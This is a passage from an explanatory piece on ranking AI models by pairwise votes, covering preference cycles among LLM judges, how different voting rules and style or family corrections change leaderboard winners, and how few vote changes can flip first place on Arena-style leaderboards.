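How common cycles appear also depends on whether a study counts trios or documents. Gupta and Kumar (2026), in *Diagnosing LLM Judge Reliability*, had four AI judges compare eight systems' summaries of 30 documents. When the judges assessed coherence, only 0.8% to 4.1% of trios formed a cycle, but a third to a half of the documents had at least one. Eight summaries make 56 trios, so even a rate of 0.8% would produce a cycle in about a third of documents if cycles occurred independently. Mistral-Small's cycles were more concentrated, and on its worst document 30% of trios formed a cycle, more than coin tosses would produce on average.

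Gupta and Kumar also tried removing the cycles by reversing as few verdicts as possible, an approach closely related to Kemeny's rule. Compared with ranking by win rate, this brought one judge's ranking closer to the human ranking, moved another's further away and made no difference for the other two. Each change involved only one pair of systems, and there were so few cycles that the choice of repair method made little difference.

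In *Prompt Perturbation for Reliable LLM Evaluation over Comparison Graphs*, Huang, Sun and Yang (2026) had more success by leaving out prompts that produced many cycles. They used GPT-5 and a smaller open model, Prometheus, to compare 20 models on 80 questions, each in five wordings. Prompts with more short cycles tended to give rankings further from Arena's. Keeping the half of the prompts with the fewest cycles reduced the average distance from Arena's ranking from 0.068 to 0.056 for GPT-5 and from 0.083 to 0.070 for Prometheus, where 0 means the same order and 1 means the reverse. For GPT-5, however, the filter helped in only five of eight subject categories. Arena's ranking is also a Bradley-Terry ranking, so matching it more closely doesn't prove that the discarded verdicts were wrong.

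### Noise, pooling or the judge?

The right response to a cycle depends on its cause. If the cycle comes from noise, the operator needs more votes. If it comes from pooling voters who want different things, more votes will only confirm it, and separate rankings may be more useful. If a single judge's own choices form a cycle, the operator may need a better judge or a clearer question.

Noise is the easiest cause to test for, because the operator can resample the votes or collect more. With 100 votes per pair, Q's 55–45 win over R in the cycle at the start would be only one standard error from an even split. The true majority could easily favor R, which would make R the Condorcet winner. With 1,000 votes per pair and the same percentages, the gap would be more than three standard errors, and noise would be an unlikely explanation.

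Pooling can create a cycle even when every voter is consistent, as in the first group of the nine-voter example. The most direct test is to split the votes by voter, language or type of prompt and check whether the cycle disappears within the groups. This requires records that the win table doesn't contain, but the table can sometimes show that pooling isn't the whole explanation. A voter with a consistent ranking can agree with at most two of the three majorities in a cycle, so if the same mix of consistent voters judged every pair, the three winning percentages can't add up to more than 200%. In the example they add up to 205%, so pooling could not fully explain the cycle if there were enough votes to exclude noise. A total below 200% would not settle whether pooling caused the cycle.

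Differences between prompts can produce a cycle, just as differences between voters can. One model may be better at code and another at letters, so a judge that is consistent on every prompt can still produce a cycle when its verdicts are averaged across prompts. To test whether the judge itself is inconsistent, an operator has to have it compare the same three answers repeatedly, with each pair shown in both orders and the instructions unchanged. If its usual verdicts still form a cycle, neither random error nor a mixture of prompts can easily explain it.

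A judge can produce similar rankings from run to run and still produce many cycles. Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Rank?*, asked three small open models to prioritize people for housing help and emergency care. Qwen2.5-7B gave the most repeatable rankings on all four datasets but had the most cycles on three of them. In their simulations, comparing more of the possible pairs made rankings more repeatable without changing the rate of cycles. If rankings vary from run to run but there are few cycles, the operator probably needs more comparisons, while a high rate of cycles is a reason to examine the judge.

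Some evidence suggests that AI models' inconsistencies go beyond noise. Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, repeatedly asked seven open models to choose between pairs of jokes, moral dilemmas, cities and isotopes. When a model with one underlying order and random errors usually chooses P over Q and Q over R, it should choose P over R at least as often as it makes either of those choices. In nearly every test, the models broke this pattern more than such errors could explain, and they still did so when the prompt's wording and order stayed fixed.

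Chawla and colleagues propose that a model may switch between several consistent orders, so that its repeated answers resemble the pooled votes of people who disagree. A statistical model with several orders often predicted the choices better than one with a single order. But for Gemma 3 12B, the best fit on three of the four tasks had only one order, even though the earlier test had rejected random error around a single order. Switching between orders can't explain those cases. The model may instead weigh different qualities depending on which two items it is comparing, in which case its preferences really would form a cycle.

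## Do real leaderboards get a different winner when the votes are recounted?

The evidence so far suggests that recounting the votes under a different rule usually doesn't change the winner. Most of the leaderboards that researchers have recounted had a model that beat every rival. Where results under other voting rules are available, nearly all of them also put that model first. The rules mostly disagreed about lower ranks. First place has changed for other reasons, such as a correction for writing style, and on one leaderboard the winner would depend on the rule if the strongest model were removed.

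### One model usually beats all the others

Gharat, Karamchandani and Nair (2026), in *Cost-Aware Best-LLM Identification using Dueling Feedback*, checked seven sets of preference votes for a Condorcet winner. Four came from Arena's leaderboards for different kinds of task, and three were public datasets, one containing early Chatbot Arena votes. All seven sets had a Condorcet winner, although the majorities in four of the seven did not form a consistent order.

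| Votes | Condorcet winner | Consistent majority order? |
|---|---|---|
| Arena, text | Llama 4 Maverick | Yes |
| Arena, search | Perplexity Reasoning Pro | Yes |
| Arena, vision | Gemini 2.5 Pro Exp | No |
| Arena, image generation | "A" (name withheld) | No |
| Early Chatbot Arena | GPT-4 | No |
| TigerLab, video generation | StableVideoDiffusion | No |
| TigerLab, image generation | Playground v2.5 | Yes |

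These are old models, but the pattern is unlikely to be luck. If coin tosses decided every pair, eight models would have a Condorcet winner only about 6% of the time.

The inconsistencies were below first place. In the vision votes, Gemini 2.0 Flash beat Gemini 1.5 Pro, Gemini 1.5 Pro beat Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet beat Gemini 2.0 Flash. Gemini 2.5 Pro Exp beat all three, so the cycle did not affect the winner. In the early Chatbot Arena votes, RWKV-4-Raven-14B beat ChatGLM-6B, and ChatGLM-6B beat GPT4All-13B-snoozy, but RWKV did not beat GPT4All. This inconsistency may mean very little, because Gharat and colleagues required only one vote per pair in this dataset, so a single vote could have decided some of these contests.

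Gharat and colleagues also tested whether the winner of each head-to-head contest always had the higher average win rate. In six of the seven datasets, at least one winner did not. In Arena's text votes, for example, DeepSeek R1 beat DeepSeek V3 but did not have a higher average. A Borda ranking of any of those six datasets would therefore fail to follow the majority on at least one pair. None of the paper's examples involves the Condorcet winner, but the paper gives only a few, so there may be other failures that do.

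The Arena lists were also short. Gharat and colleagues needed each model's running cost, so they excluded models without a published price, and only five remained on the text list. Llama 4 Maverick beat the other four, but that doesn't show it would have beaten every model on Arena at the time.

### Applying the rules to a full win table

Gharat and colleagues printed the whole win table for the image-generation votes, so anyone can recount them. Each entry below is the percentage of votes that the row's model won against the column's model. The last two columns show the results under Borda's and Copeland's rules. The Borda score is again the sum of a model's win rates.

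| | A | B | C | D | E | F | G | H | Borda | Copeland |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | – | 62 | 60 | 63 | 64 | 68 | 72 | 74 | 4.63 | 7 |
| **B** | 38 | – | 49 | 52 | 50 | 60 | 60 | 67 | 3.76 | 4.5 |
| **C** | 40 | 51 | – | 48 | 51 | 58 | 58 | 64 | 3.70 | 5 |
| **D** | 37 | 48 | 52 | – | 50 | 57 | 62 | 65 | 3.71 | 4.5 |
| **E** | 36 | 50 | 49 | 50 | – | 59 | 59 | 65 | 3.68 | 4 |
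| **F** | 32 | 40 | 42 | 43 | 41 | – | 50 | 56 | 3.04 | 1.5 |
| **G** | 28 | 40 | 42 | 38 | 41 | 50 | – | 58 | 2.97 | 1.5 |
| **H** | 26 | 33 | 36 | 35 | 35 | 44 | 42 | – | 2.51 | 0 |

A wins under every rule. It beats all seven rivals, and its average win rate is 66%, compared with 54% for B. Second place depends on the rule. B is second under Borda, but C is second under Copeland because C beats five models, while B beats four and ties with one.

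Now suppose we remove A, perhaps because a buyer finds it too expensive or its developer withdraws it from the leaderboard. The other seven models' results against each other stay the same, but there is no longer a Condorcet winner, because B beats D, D beats C and C beats B.

| Rule | First place without A |
|---|---|
| Condorcet | No winner |
| Copeland | C, with 5 points |
| Borda | B, with 3.38, ahead of D with 3.34 |
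| Bradley-Terry, with equal votes per pair | B |
| Ranked pairs | B |
| Kemeny | B |
| Maximal lottery | B 40%, C 40%, D 20% |

Ranked pairs and Kemeny put B first because the smallest majority in the cycle is C's 51% win over B. Borda puts B first because B did better than C against the weaker models F, G and H. This is the same kind of disagreement as in the five-vote example, but with real votes.

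This result is also fragile. The table's win rates are rounded, and B's result against E is listed as exactly 50%. If B narrowly won that contest, it would tie with C under Copeland. The table also gives no vote counts, so some of the 51% and 52% majorities could be noise.

Removing A has a smaller effect, which is to swap C and E in the Borda ranking. C leads E by 3.70 to 3.68 with A on the list, but E leads C by 3.32 to 3.30 without it. A's presence helps C because C lost to A by 60 to 40, while E lost by 64 to 36. These gaps are small enough for rounding to matter, but the swap shows how a dominant model can affect the order of the models below it.

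### Recounts of task benchmarks

Task benchmarks can be recounted too, by treating each task as a voter. On the Atari games, Elo and every voting rule put the agent Rainbow first, even though Lanctot and colleagues found in their 2023 paper that no two of the 54 games ranked the eight agents in the same order. The rules' rankings differed only in the position of A3C, which was second under plurality, third under single transferable vote, fifth under Borda and Copeland, and fourth under the remaining rules. A3C came first in many games and did poorly in others, so it ranked higher under rules that give extra weight to first places.

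Nash averaging, which uses scores instead of votes, was the only method that took sole first place away from Rainbow. It treats evaluation as a game in which one player picks an agent to get a high score and the other picks a task to keep that score low. It ranks agents by their average score on the mixture of tasks the second player would choose. On Atari, that mixture included only four of the 54 games, and Rainbow tied for first with three other agents. When Lanctot and colleagues added human scores and an agent that acts at random, human players replaced one of the four agents in the tie, and only one of the original four games remained in the mixture.

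GPT-4 won under every voting rule on AgentBench, but it lost its sole lead in the same way under Nash averaging. The method put 86.5% of the weight on a web-shopping task, the only one of the eight tasks on which GPT-4 did not come first, and GPT-4 tied with GPT-3.5 Turbo. Someone who expects an opponent to choose the hardest tasks might want this result. For most users, this is a strange way to pick a model because it ignores six of the eight tasks.

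Changing the voting rule therefore had little effect on which model came first in either benchmark, but changing how much each task counted had a large effect. First place can be just as stable in games between models, as Game Arena's Werewolf results showed.

### Ties on right-or-wrong questions

Hariri and colleagues' comparison of 72 ranking methods covers many more rules, but only on mathematics questions. Using all 80 attempts at each question, the average correlation with the accuracy ranking was between 0.93 and 0.95, depending on the competition. With 20 models, this means about five of the 190 pairs were in a different order. The least similar method differed on roughly 20 to 30 pairs. Several of these outliers were versions of minimax, which picks the model whose worst head-to-head defeat is smallest.

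Agreement between whole rankings doesn't show whether first place changed, but the leader had a comfortable margin. On AIME 2025, for example, Qwen3-Thinking answered 80.4% of questions correctly, and second-place Qwen3-4B answered 72.9%. Any method that reproduced the accuracy order must have put Qwen3-Thinking first there.

Part of the disagreement came from how the methods treat ties, which are questions that both models get right or both get wrong. A basic Bradley-Terry fit, which drops ties, matched the accuracy order exactly in only one of the four competitions, while a version that includes them matched it in all four.

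Hariri and colleagues constructed an example in which dropping ties changes the winner. Three models, here called X, Y and Z, answer eight questions.

| Number of questions | X | Y | Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Wrong | Right | Right |
| 3 | Right | Wrong | Wrong |
| 3 | Right | Right | Wrong |

X answers six questions correctly, Y five and Z two. X also beats Y by 3 to 2 and Z by 6 to 2, so it is the Condorcet winner. But a Bradley-Terry fit that leaves out ties puts Y about 5 points ahead of X on the chess rating scale. Y has three wins, no losses and five ties against Z, so without the ties its record is a perfect 3–0, while X has two losses to Z.

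Counting each tie as half a win puts X back in first place, with 10.5 wins to Y's 9 and Z's 4.5. The basic fit would still put Y first if there were eight thousand questions instead of eight, with results in the same proportions.

Ties are too common on preference leaderboards to ignore. In the Arena votes discussed next, voters called a tie in 35% of comparisons between unrelated models and in over 40% of comparisons between closely related ones. An operator who says only that a leaderboard uses Bradley-Terry hasn't said how it handles ties, which can affect the winner.

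### Does one score per model fit the votes?

The rules all pick the same winner when win rates follow the Bradley-Terry formula, so testing the formula shows how much room there is for different winners. *Similar Models, Broken Odds* (Bakshi, Bose and colleagues, 2026) tests it on 1,799,991 Arena votes cast on 129 models between April 2023 and August 2024.

The test checks whether votes between near-identical models are more one-sided than their scores predict. When two options are nearly identical, people compare them on the few details that differ, so even a slightly better option can win most of the time. The economist Gerard Debreu described this problem in 1960 using the example of two recordings of the same piece of music. Language models come in families of near-copies, so Bakshi and colleagues expected to see the same effect in votes between models in the same family.

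For example, Llama 3 70B should beat Llama 3 8B 60.3% of the time, judging by their results against the same other models, but it won 64.7% of their 7,797 head-to-head votes, not counting ties.

To measure the effect across the leaderboard, the researchers sorted pairs of models by how closely related they were, without looking at the votes. They then added a multiplier k to the formula:

log-odds that x beats y = k × (s(x) − s(y)).

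For unrelated models, k is 1. For each kind of related pair, k was estimated along with the scores. A value above 1 means votes are more one-sided than an ordinary Bradley-Terry fit allows.

| Relation | Pairs | Multiplier | 95% interval | Multiplier in 2025 votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Versions of one model | 17 | 1.37 | 1.20–1.76 | 1.24 |
| Sizes in one generation | 49 | 1.26 | 1.14–1.34 | 1.15 |
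| Other models from one lab | 119 | 1.12 | 1.01–1.19 | 1.17 |

The main estimates exclude ties and pairs with fewer than 50 other votes, leaving 1.14 million votes. A multiplier of 1.37 raises a predicted win rate from 55% to 57%, or from 70% to 76%, so the formula is only moderately wrong about close relatives.

A second test gave nearly the same answer without fitting scores to the whole leaderboard. For each pair, Bakshi and colleagues compared the direct result with the result implied by votes against shared opponents. Direct results were 0.99 times as one-sided as indirect ones for unrelated models, 1.28 times for versions, 1.23 times for sizes and 1.10 times for other models from the same lab.

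Timing doesn't seem to explain the multiplier for versions, even though Arena often compares a new model with its predecessor soon after launch. Unrelated models that joined Arena within two weeks of each other had a multiplier of 0.99, and leaving out each model's first four weeks raised the multiplier for versions to 1.64.

The estimates are more sensitive to ties. If each tie counts as half a win, as on Arena, the three multipliers fall to 1.19, 1.10 and 1.06, because relatives tie more often than other models and half-wins move their results towards 50%. The two errors partly cancel, so the formula fits Arena's way of counting better than the headline figures suggest.

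The 135,634 votes from 2025, on 53 models, point in the same direction but are weaker evidence. Taken together, the three multipliers differed clearly from 1, but with a minimum of 50 votes per pair, the interval for each one reached or nearly reached 1.

It is less certain why pairs of related models differ from other pairs than that they do. How similarly two models worded their answers explained almost all of the difference in the 2025 votes, but not in the 2024 votes. Voters may also disagree about qualities that related models share, which would make comparisons with other models look closer to even. Arena's data can't separate this from the effect of similar answers.

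### Why the order barely moved

Correcting for the relations between models left the leaderboard almost unchanged. In the larger dataset, models moved 2.2 points on average and 8 at most. No model's rank changed by more than three places, and no two related models swapped order. Bakshi and colleagues report a correlation of 0.9999 between the old and new rankings. These figures don't show whether first place changed, but a change is unlikely unless the leaders were very close.

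One reason is that about 89% of the votes were between unrelated models. If a model leads a sibling by 100 points, Bradley-Terry predicts a win rate of 64%, and multiplying that lead by 1.37 raises the prediction to about 69%. On a list of 129 models where every pair counts equally, this adds only about 0.04 percentage points to the stronger model's average win rate, or roughly a quarter of a point on Arena's scale.

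The correction multiplies the gap between two models by a positive number, which changes the size of the gap but not which model is ahead. The model with the highest corrected score would still have a better than even chance against every rival, so it would be the Condorcet winner. The correction can't reveal cycles, or a leader that loses to the model below it, because it assumes that neither exists. The small movement is therefore good evidence that family resemblance doesn't distort the order much, but weaker evidence that Copeland's rule would give the same result, since nobody in this study counted the majorities.

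A different correction, based on how similar two models' answers were, moved some models by up to 21 points in the 2025 votes. Most of these models wrote answers unlike other models' answers. A 21-point shift would cover most of the gap between first and tenth place on Arena's text leaderboard in late November 2026. By contrast, if the 1.26 multiplier applied to the size of the gap between the top two models there, Gemini 4 Carbon and Argon, Carbon's predicted win rate against Argon would rise only from 51.0% to 51.3%.

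The correction matters more to someone comparing two particular models. Bakshi and colleagues tested it on votes they had held back from the fit. Plain scores gave odds between related models that were about 9% too close to even, and the correction roughly halved this error. But most of its gain in predicting votes came from predicting ties better. When the researchers fixed the correction in advance and applied it to newer models, the improvement in head-to-head odds was too small to confirm.

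A lab that wants to know whether its new version beats the old one should therefore compare them directly. In the researchers' simulations, about 260 direct votes were enough to estimate the win rate to within about 3 percentage points. Estimates based on votes against other models were off by about 2.5 points, no matter how many votes were used.

Arena's votes can't show what happens when people choose among more than two answers, so Bakshi and colleagues tested this with four AI judges, which made 138,400 choices from two or three answers at a time. When a near-copy of one answer replaced an unrelated answer, it took votes mainly from the answer it resembled. The odds that a judge would pick the third answer over the copied one rose by about 10%. Within individual prompts, the average effect was smaller and could have been zero. To the extent that the effect is real, a leaderboard where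 people picked their favorite of several answers would have its own clone problem. Showing two answers at a time avoids that problem.

### A correction for style changed the winner

Arena's style control addresses a different problem. People may prefer an answer because it is long or neatly formatted, and an operator may not want to reward that. Style control adds terms to the Bradley-Terry formula:

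log-odds that x beats y = s(x) − s(y) + b₁d₁ + b₂d₂ + …

Each d is a difference in style between the two answers, such as how much bold text they contain, and each b is the estimated effect of that difference on votes. The scores then estimate which answer people would prefer if both had the same style.

Unlike a multiplier, an added term can reverse the predicted winner. If x leads y only because x uses more lists, removing the effect of lists can put y ahead.

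A medical leaderboard got a different winner when its votes were reanalyzed. *MedArena* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) collected 1,571 preferences on 12 models from 357 clinicians, who asked their own questions and compared two unnamed answers. Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking had the highest Bradley-Terry score, followed by Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4o. When the researchers controlled for length, headings, lists, bold text and citations, Gemini 2.5 Pro came first and Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking third.

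Wu and colleagues describe the rankings as stable because the scores with and without style control had a correlation of 0.96. That fairly describes the list as a whole, but it can mislead a reader who only wants to know which model is best. Their Elo and Bradley-Terry ratings had a correlation of 0.95, which also doesn't guarantee that both had the same leader. Some of the difference between those two sets of ratings may come from Elo's slow adjustment, since the researchers used a K of only 4 and had about 260 votes per model.

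The change of winner at MedArena is also weak evidence about which model was better. Each pair of models received only 24 votes on average, so the leading scores are uncertain with or without the correction. Bold text and lists had a statistically significant effect in the full model. Length did not, even though the preferred answers were longer (a median of 4,386 characters compared with 3,804).

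It is also reasonable to argue against correcting for style, because clear formatting can help a busy doctor find the right dose, and then it is part of what makes the answer good. Some of the clinicians who explained their votes gave clearer presentation as their reason. The case for style control is stronger when formatting wins votes without making an answer more useful, but it's impossible to tell these two situations apart from the votes alone.

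Style control changes the evidence used to pick a winner, not the rule for picking one, so an operator could in principle combine it with any rule, including Condorcet or Borda. In practice, the adjustment is part of a Bradley-Terry fit, which gives each model one score and so can't show whether a different model would win the most head-to-head contests.

### When the choice of rule matters

The image-generation table suggests that a winner is safe when, like A, it beats every rival and also has the highest win rate against each one. A won 62% of votes against B, for example, and the next best model against B won 51%. An operator could remove or clone any of the other seven models, and A would still be first under Condorcet, Copeland and Borda. C lacks this protection in the five-vote example because A does better than C against B.

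The choice of rule can change which model comes first when two leaders are nearly even head-to-head and the one that loses that matchup does better against the other models. B and C were in this position once A was removed.

Several of these recounts had a clear leader, such as GPT-4 on AgentBench or Rainbow on Atari, so the agreement between voting rules isn't surprising. The top of Arena's text leaderboard in late 2026 looked more like the close group behind A, where one model could easily win the direct comparison while another has the better average. Agreement about older, dominant models is therefore weak evidence that every rule would pick the same winner on that leaderboard.

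## Is the lead large enough for any rule to settle?

In mid-November 2026, Gemini 4 Carbon led Gemini 4 Argon by four points at the top of Arena's text leaderboard. That lead was too small to establish reliably which model people preferred under any rule, including Arena's scoring and a count of the direct votes between the two.

### What a four-point lead is worth

On the 400-point scale, a four-point lead predicts a win rate of 1/(1 + 10^(−4/400)), or 50.6%. If the scores are right, Carbon should win about 506 of every 1,000 votes against Argon.

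An operator could check this by counting only the votes between the two models. If n voters choose independently and split almost evenly, the 95% confidence interval for the win rate extends about 0.98/√n on either side of the observed rate, or about 10 percentage points with 100 votes and 1 point with 10,000. It takes about 29,000 votes to narrow that margin to the size of Carbon's lead, which is just under 0.6 points above an even split. The table gives the same calculation for other leads.

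| Lead in points | Predicted win rate | Direct votes needed |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 50.6% | 29,000 |
| 7 | 51.0% | 9,500 |
| 26 | 53.7% | 685 |
| 100 | 64.0% | 45 |

Collecting 29,000 votes would still give only an even chance of a clear result, because the observed rate will fall below the true rate about half the time, and the interval will then include 50%. An 80% chance takes about 59,000 votes. Fewer votes are needed if some are ties. If 35% are ties, each counted as half a win, and the win rate is still 50.6%, an even chance takes about 19,000 votes.

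Carbon had far fewer votes than any of these figures. Arena listed 4,273 across its matchups with all rivals. Even if all of them had come from matchups with Argon, the margin of error would still have been 1.5 percentage points.

### Borrowing votes from other contests

Small leads are a bigger problem for Condorcet's and Copeland's rules than for Bradley-Terry. Under a majority rule, only votes between Carbon and Argon can show which of them beats the other. To confirm a Condorcet winner, the operator has to settle every contest involving the leader. Most of these need few votes, since 45 are enough when one model is 100 points stronger, but the few close ones can each take thousands. If no model beats all the others, Copeland's rule also depends on close contests between the leader's rivals.

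Bradley-Terry can also use the two models' votes against other rivals, though each of these votes is weaker evidence than a direct one. Among models of similar strength, detecting a four-point gap without any direct votes would take about 58,000 votes on each of the two models, or 116,000 in total. But each of those votes also helps with many other comparisons. To detect a four-point gap between every pair of Arena's 427 models, a majority rule would need about 2.6 billion votes, while Bradley-Terry would need about 12 million. Arena already has more than nine million votes.

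The saving depends on the assumption that one score per model is enough. That assumption fails in the five-vote example, where more votes would make the estimate of A's lead in score more precise but no better at predicting the result of A's contest with C. An operator can therefore use votes from other contests to learn which model has the higher score, but can use them to learn which of two models people prefer only if the formula holds for that pair.

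Choosing pairs carefully helps the majority rules more than it helps Bradley-Terry. In a simulation built from 213,576 Arena votes, Chiang and colleagues compared random pairing with a schedule that favored the most informative pairs. Random pairing needed 54% more votes to estimate the win table to a given precision, but only 5% more to estimate the Bradley-Terry scores.

### From votes to intervals

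A common way to calculate a confidence interval for a score is the bootstrap. The operator draws votes at random from the recorded ones, putting each back after drawing it, until the new set is as large as the original. Some votes appear several times in the new set and others not at all. The operator fits the scores to this set, then repeats the process many times. In the simplest version, the interval is the range that contains the middle 95% of a model's scores from these repetitions.

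Chiang and colleagues tried a version of the bootstrap but chose a formula for calculating the interval from a single fit, because the formula gave narrower intervals in large samples. Arena's current code also uses a formula, and LMArena says this is one reason it runs more than 30 times faster than the old code.

With enough votes, the formula that Chiang and colleagues chose gives valid intervals even if win rates don't follow Bradley-Terry. But the intervals are for the best-fitting Bradley-Terry score and don't include the error from using it to predict a particular contest. A narrow interval therefore isn't evidence that the leader would win a direct vote.

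In mid-November, Carbon led Argon by 4 points. Carbon's interval was ±10 points. Argon's was ±5 because it had about five times as many votes, and quadrupling the votes halves the interval. If the two errors were independent, the interval on the lead was ±11 points, so Carbon could plausibly have been anywhere from 7 points behind to 15 ahead.

### Shared ranks

Arena originally used these intervals to rank models. A model's rank was one plus the number of models whose intervals lay entirely above its own, so two models with overlapping intervals could both be first.

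Arena now uses that number as the best rank in a model's rank spread. The worst rank is one plus the number of other models whose upper limit is above that model's lower limit. The table shows how this worked for the top four models in mid-November.

| Model | Score interval | Rank spread |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 1516–1536 | 1–3 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 1517–1527 | 1–3 |
| Third place (Meta) | 1505–1517 | 1–8 |
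| Fourth place (Anthropic) | 1501–1513 | 3–10 |

Three models could have been first. Meta's model was 15 points behind Carbon, but no other model's interval lay entirely above its own.

Two models with overlapping rank spreads aren't always tied, although Arena describes them that way in its explanation of the spreads. Carbon's spread and that of Anthropic's model both include third place, but their score intervals don't overlap, so Carbon is ahead by Arena's own figures. Score intervals are therefore a better way to compare two models.

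Overlapping intervals don't prove that two models are tied. Intervals of ±10 and ±5 separate only when the gap is more than 15 points, although a gap of just over 11 would be significant in a test of two models chosen in advance. Some extra caution is justified, because a rank depends on many comparisons at once and nobody chose the two leaders in advance. Chiang and colleagues therefore widened the intervals until all of them were likely to be right at the same time.

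The intervals matter most when a model has few votes. Arena's list dated 21 December 2025, which covered 178 models and 52,096 votes, ranked a Baidu model first with only 179 votes. The model's score was 1503 ± 47 and its rank spread was 1 to 38, so its first place meant little.

More votes can reduce the uncertainty in a lead, but the added votes may come from a different mix of prompts. When Arena began counting votes from its ordinary chat in May 2026, it expected narrower intervals and steadier ranks. It also noted that the new prompts tended to be longer and harder, with more coding. The scores became more precise but measured performance on a somewhat different set of tasks.

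### Removing a few votes

Confidence intervals show how much a score might change with a new random sample of votes. *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings* (Huang, Shen and colleagues, 2025) instead looks for the smallest set of recorded votes whose removal would change first place.

Testing every set of votes would take too long, since 57,477 votes contain about 1.7 billion pairs alone. Huang and colleagues instead estimated how much each vote contributed to the gap between two models. They removed the votes that did most to keep the leader ahead, then refitted the scores to check that the order had changed. Every reversal they report is therefore real, but their method can miss a smaller set that would also reverse the order.

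| Data | Votes or games removed | Total | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena, human voters | 2 | 57,477 | 0.003% |
| NBA basketball | 17 | 109,892 | 0.015% |
| Chatbot Arena, AI judge | 9 | 49,938 | 0.018% |
| Vision Arena | 28 | 29,845 | 0.09% |
| WebDev Arena | 18 | 10,501 | 0.17% |
| Search Arena | 61 | 24,469 | 0.25% |
| MT-bench, AI judge | 40 | 2,400 | 1.67% |
| Professional tennis | 6 | 278 | 2.16% |
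| MT-bench, expert judges | 92 | 3,355 | 2.74% |

On Chatbot Arena, removing two votes was enough to make two preview versions of GPT-4 swap first and second place. In both votes, one of them had lost to a much weaker model, Vicuna-13B in one case and StripedHyena-Nous-7B in the other. Upsets like these have a large effect under Bradley-Terry, where a loss by a model with a 95% chance of winning counts almost twice as much as a loss in an even contest.

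Those two votes would almost certainly not have mattered under Condorcet's or Copeland's rule, since GPT-4 would still have beaten both weak models by a majority. But if the direct contest between the two GPT-4 versions was close, a few votes in that contest could have decided first place under either rule. Huang and colleagues tested only Bradley-Terry, so we can't tell from their results which rule was more fragile.

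This result is a worst case. When Huang and colleagues removed 1% of the Chatbot Arena votes at random, the leader stayed the same in 77 of 100 trials. On every other dataset, the leader stayed the same in all 100 trials.

Being able to erase a lead by removing a small percentage of votes also doesn't prove that the lead is noise. Suppose one model wins 50.6% of 29,000 direct votes, which is just enough to be statistically significant. It is ahead by about 334 votes, so removing that many of its wins, or 1.2% of the total, would produce a tie. With more votes, a lead that is only just significant depends on an even smaller share of them, so the 1% threshold that Huang and colleagues use for robustness is harder to meet on a large leaderboard than on a small one.

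The size of the lead explains much of the variation. When Huang and colleagues deleted the second-placed model from the Chatbot Arena data, the number of votes needed to change the leader rose from two to 38. Deleting the second- to fifth-placed models raised it to 63. Huang and colleagues suggest that MT-bench was more robust because it used expert judges and 80 carefully designed questions. That is plausible, but MT-bench also had only six models, so its leader may have had fewer close rivals.

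Sharing ranks between models with overlapping intervals made the Chatbot Arena result only slightly less fragile. Removing 29 votes, or 0.05%, was still enough to change which models shared first place. On Search Arena, sharing ranks reduced the number of removals needed from 61 to 25. Shared ranks still need a cutoff, and a few votes can move a model across it.

Huang and colleagues recommend asking voters how confident they are. The answers would partly show how strong each preference is, which the win table doesn't record, and an operator could give hesitant votes less weight.

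### Adding and reversing votes

Oyarhoseini, Lin and Karimi (2026), in *A Unified Perturbation Framework for Analyzing Leaderboard Stability and Manipulation*, tested leads by adding and reversing votes as well as removing them. They estimated the effect of changing individual votes, then refitted the scores to check the result. They searched for changes affecting up to 5% of the votes.

| Data | Removed | Reversed | Added |
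|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena, human voters | 5 | 3 | 9 |
| Chatbot Arena, AI judge | 9 | 6 | 21 |
| MT-bench, expert judges | 92 | 46 | No change found |
| Vision Arena | 50 | 25 | No change found |

The five removals on Chatbot Arena exceed the two that Huang and colleagues found in the same data. Neither method is certain to find the smallest set, so the lower number is the better guide to how fragile the lead was.

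Reversing a vote usually has about twice the effect of removing it, because the leader loses a win and a rival gains one. Adding votes can also matter. On Chatbot Arena, nine extra votes could change the leader even when the higher-rated model won every one of them, so the choice of which pairs to compare could be enough to change the leader without any dishonest voting.

In some tests, Oyarhoseini and colleagues also required that the two models' confidence intervals no longer overlap. Meeting this requirement took about 13 times as many changes on average. However, they ran these tests at a different rank on each leaderboard, such as between 22nd and 23rd place on Chatbot Arena, so the figure doesn't apply directly to first place.

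The same calculations can help an honest operator decide which votes to collect next. On Chatbot Arena, adding 25 well-chosen votes reduced a measure of the total uncertainty in the scores by about 1%, while adding random votes slightly increased it.

### Which rule is hardest to rig?

*How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* (Gordienko, Schollmeyer and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence about how different rules resist tampering in benchmarks made up of many tasks. It treats each task as a voter that ranks the models. A developer can influence a task's ranking by training its model on that task's test questions. The benchmark's robustness for a given model is the smallest number of tasks the developer would have to train on to put that model first.

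They compared four rules. The first ranks models by their mean score across tasks, and the second by their median score. The third, mean win rate, is close to Borda's rule. It takes the share of models that a model matches or beats on each task and averages it across tasks. The fourth, pairwise majority, requires the winner to match or beat each rival on at least half of the tasks. The table gives the number of tasks needed for the median model.

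| Rule | MMLU (57 subjects) | BIG-Bench Hard (24 tasks) |
|---|---|---|
| Mean score | 16 (28%) | 13 (54%) |
| Median score | 23 (40%) | 12 (50%) |
| Pairwise majority | 29 (51%) | 12 (50%) |
| Mean win rate | 44.5 (78%) | 22 (92%) |

Mean win rate needed the most tampering on both benchmarks. Under pairwise majority, a developer never has to train on more than half the tasks, rounded up, because a model that comes first on half of them can't lose to anyone by a majority. Under mean win rate, the model's results on the remaining tasks still count. If it comes first on half the tasks and near the bottom on the others, its average is about 50%, which is probably too low to win.

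This is a good argument for Borda's rule if the concern is a developer pushing a mediocre model into first place. It is weaker for models already near the top, whose developers have the most to gain from a little tampering. On BIG-Bench Hard, training on five tasks or fewer could put 0.49% of the 4,507 models first under mean win rate, compared with 0.33% under pairwise majority. On MMLU, it could put one of the 22 models (5%) first under each rule. These differences are too small to show that either rule is better at preventing tampering from putting a strong contender first.

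Gordienko and colleagues also proved that finding the cheapest set of tasks to train on is computationally hard in general under Borda's rule and mean win rate. This offers little protection in practice, since standard software solved the problem exactly for both benchmarks. Their analysis also favors the developer by assuming that training on a task produces a perfect score on that task and doesn't harm performance on others.

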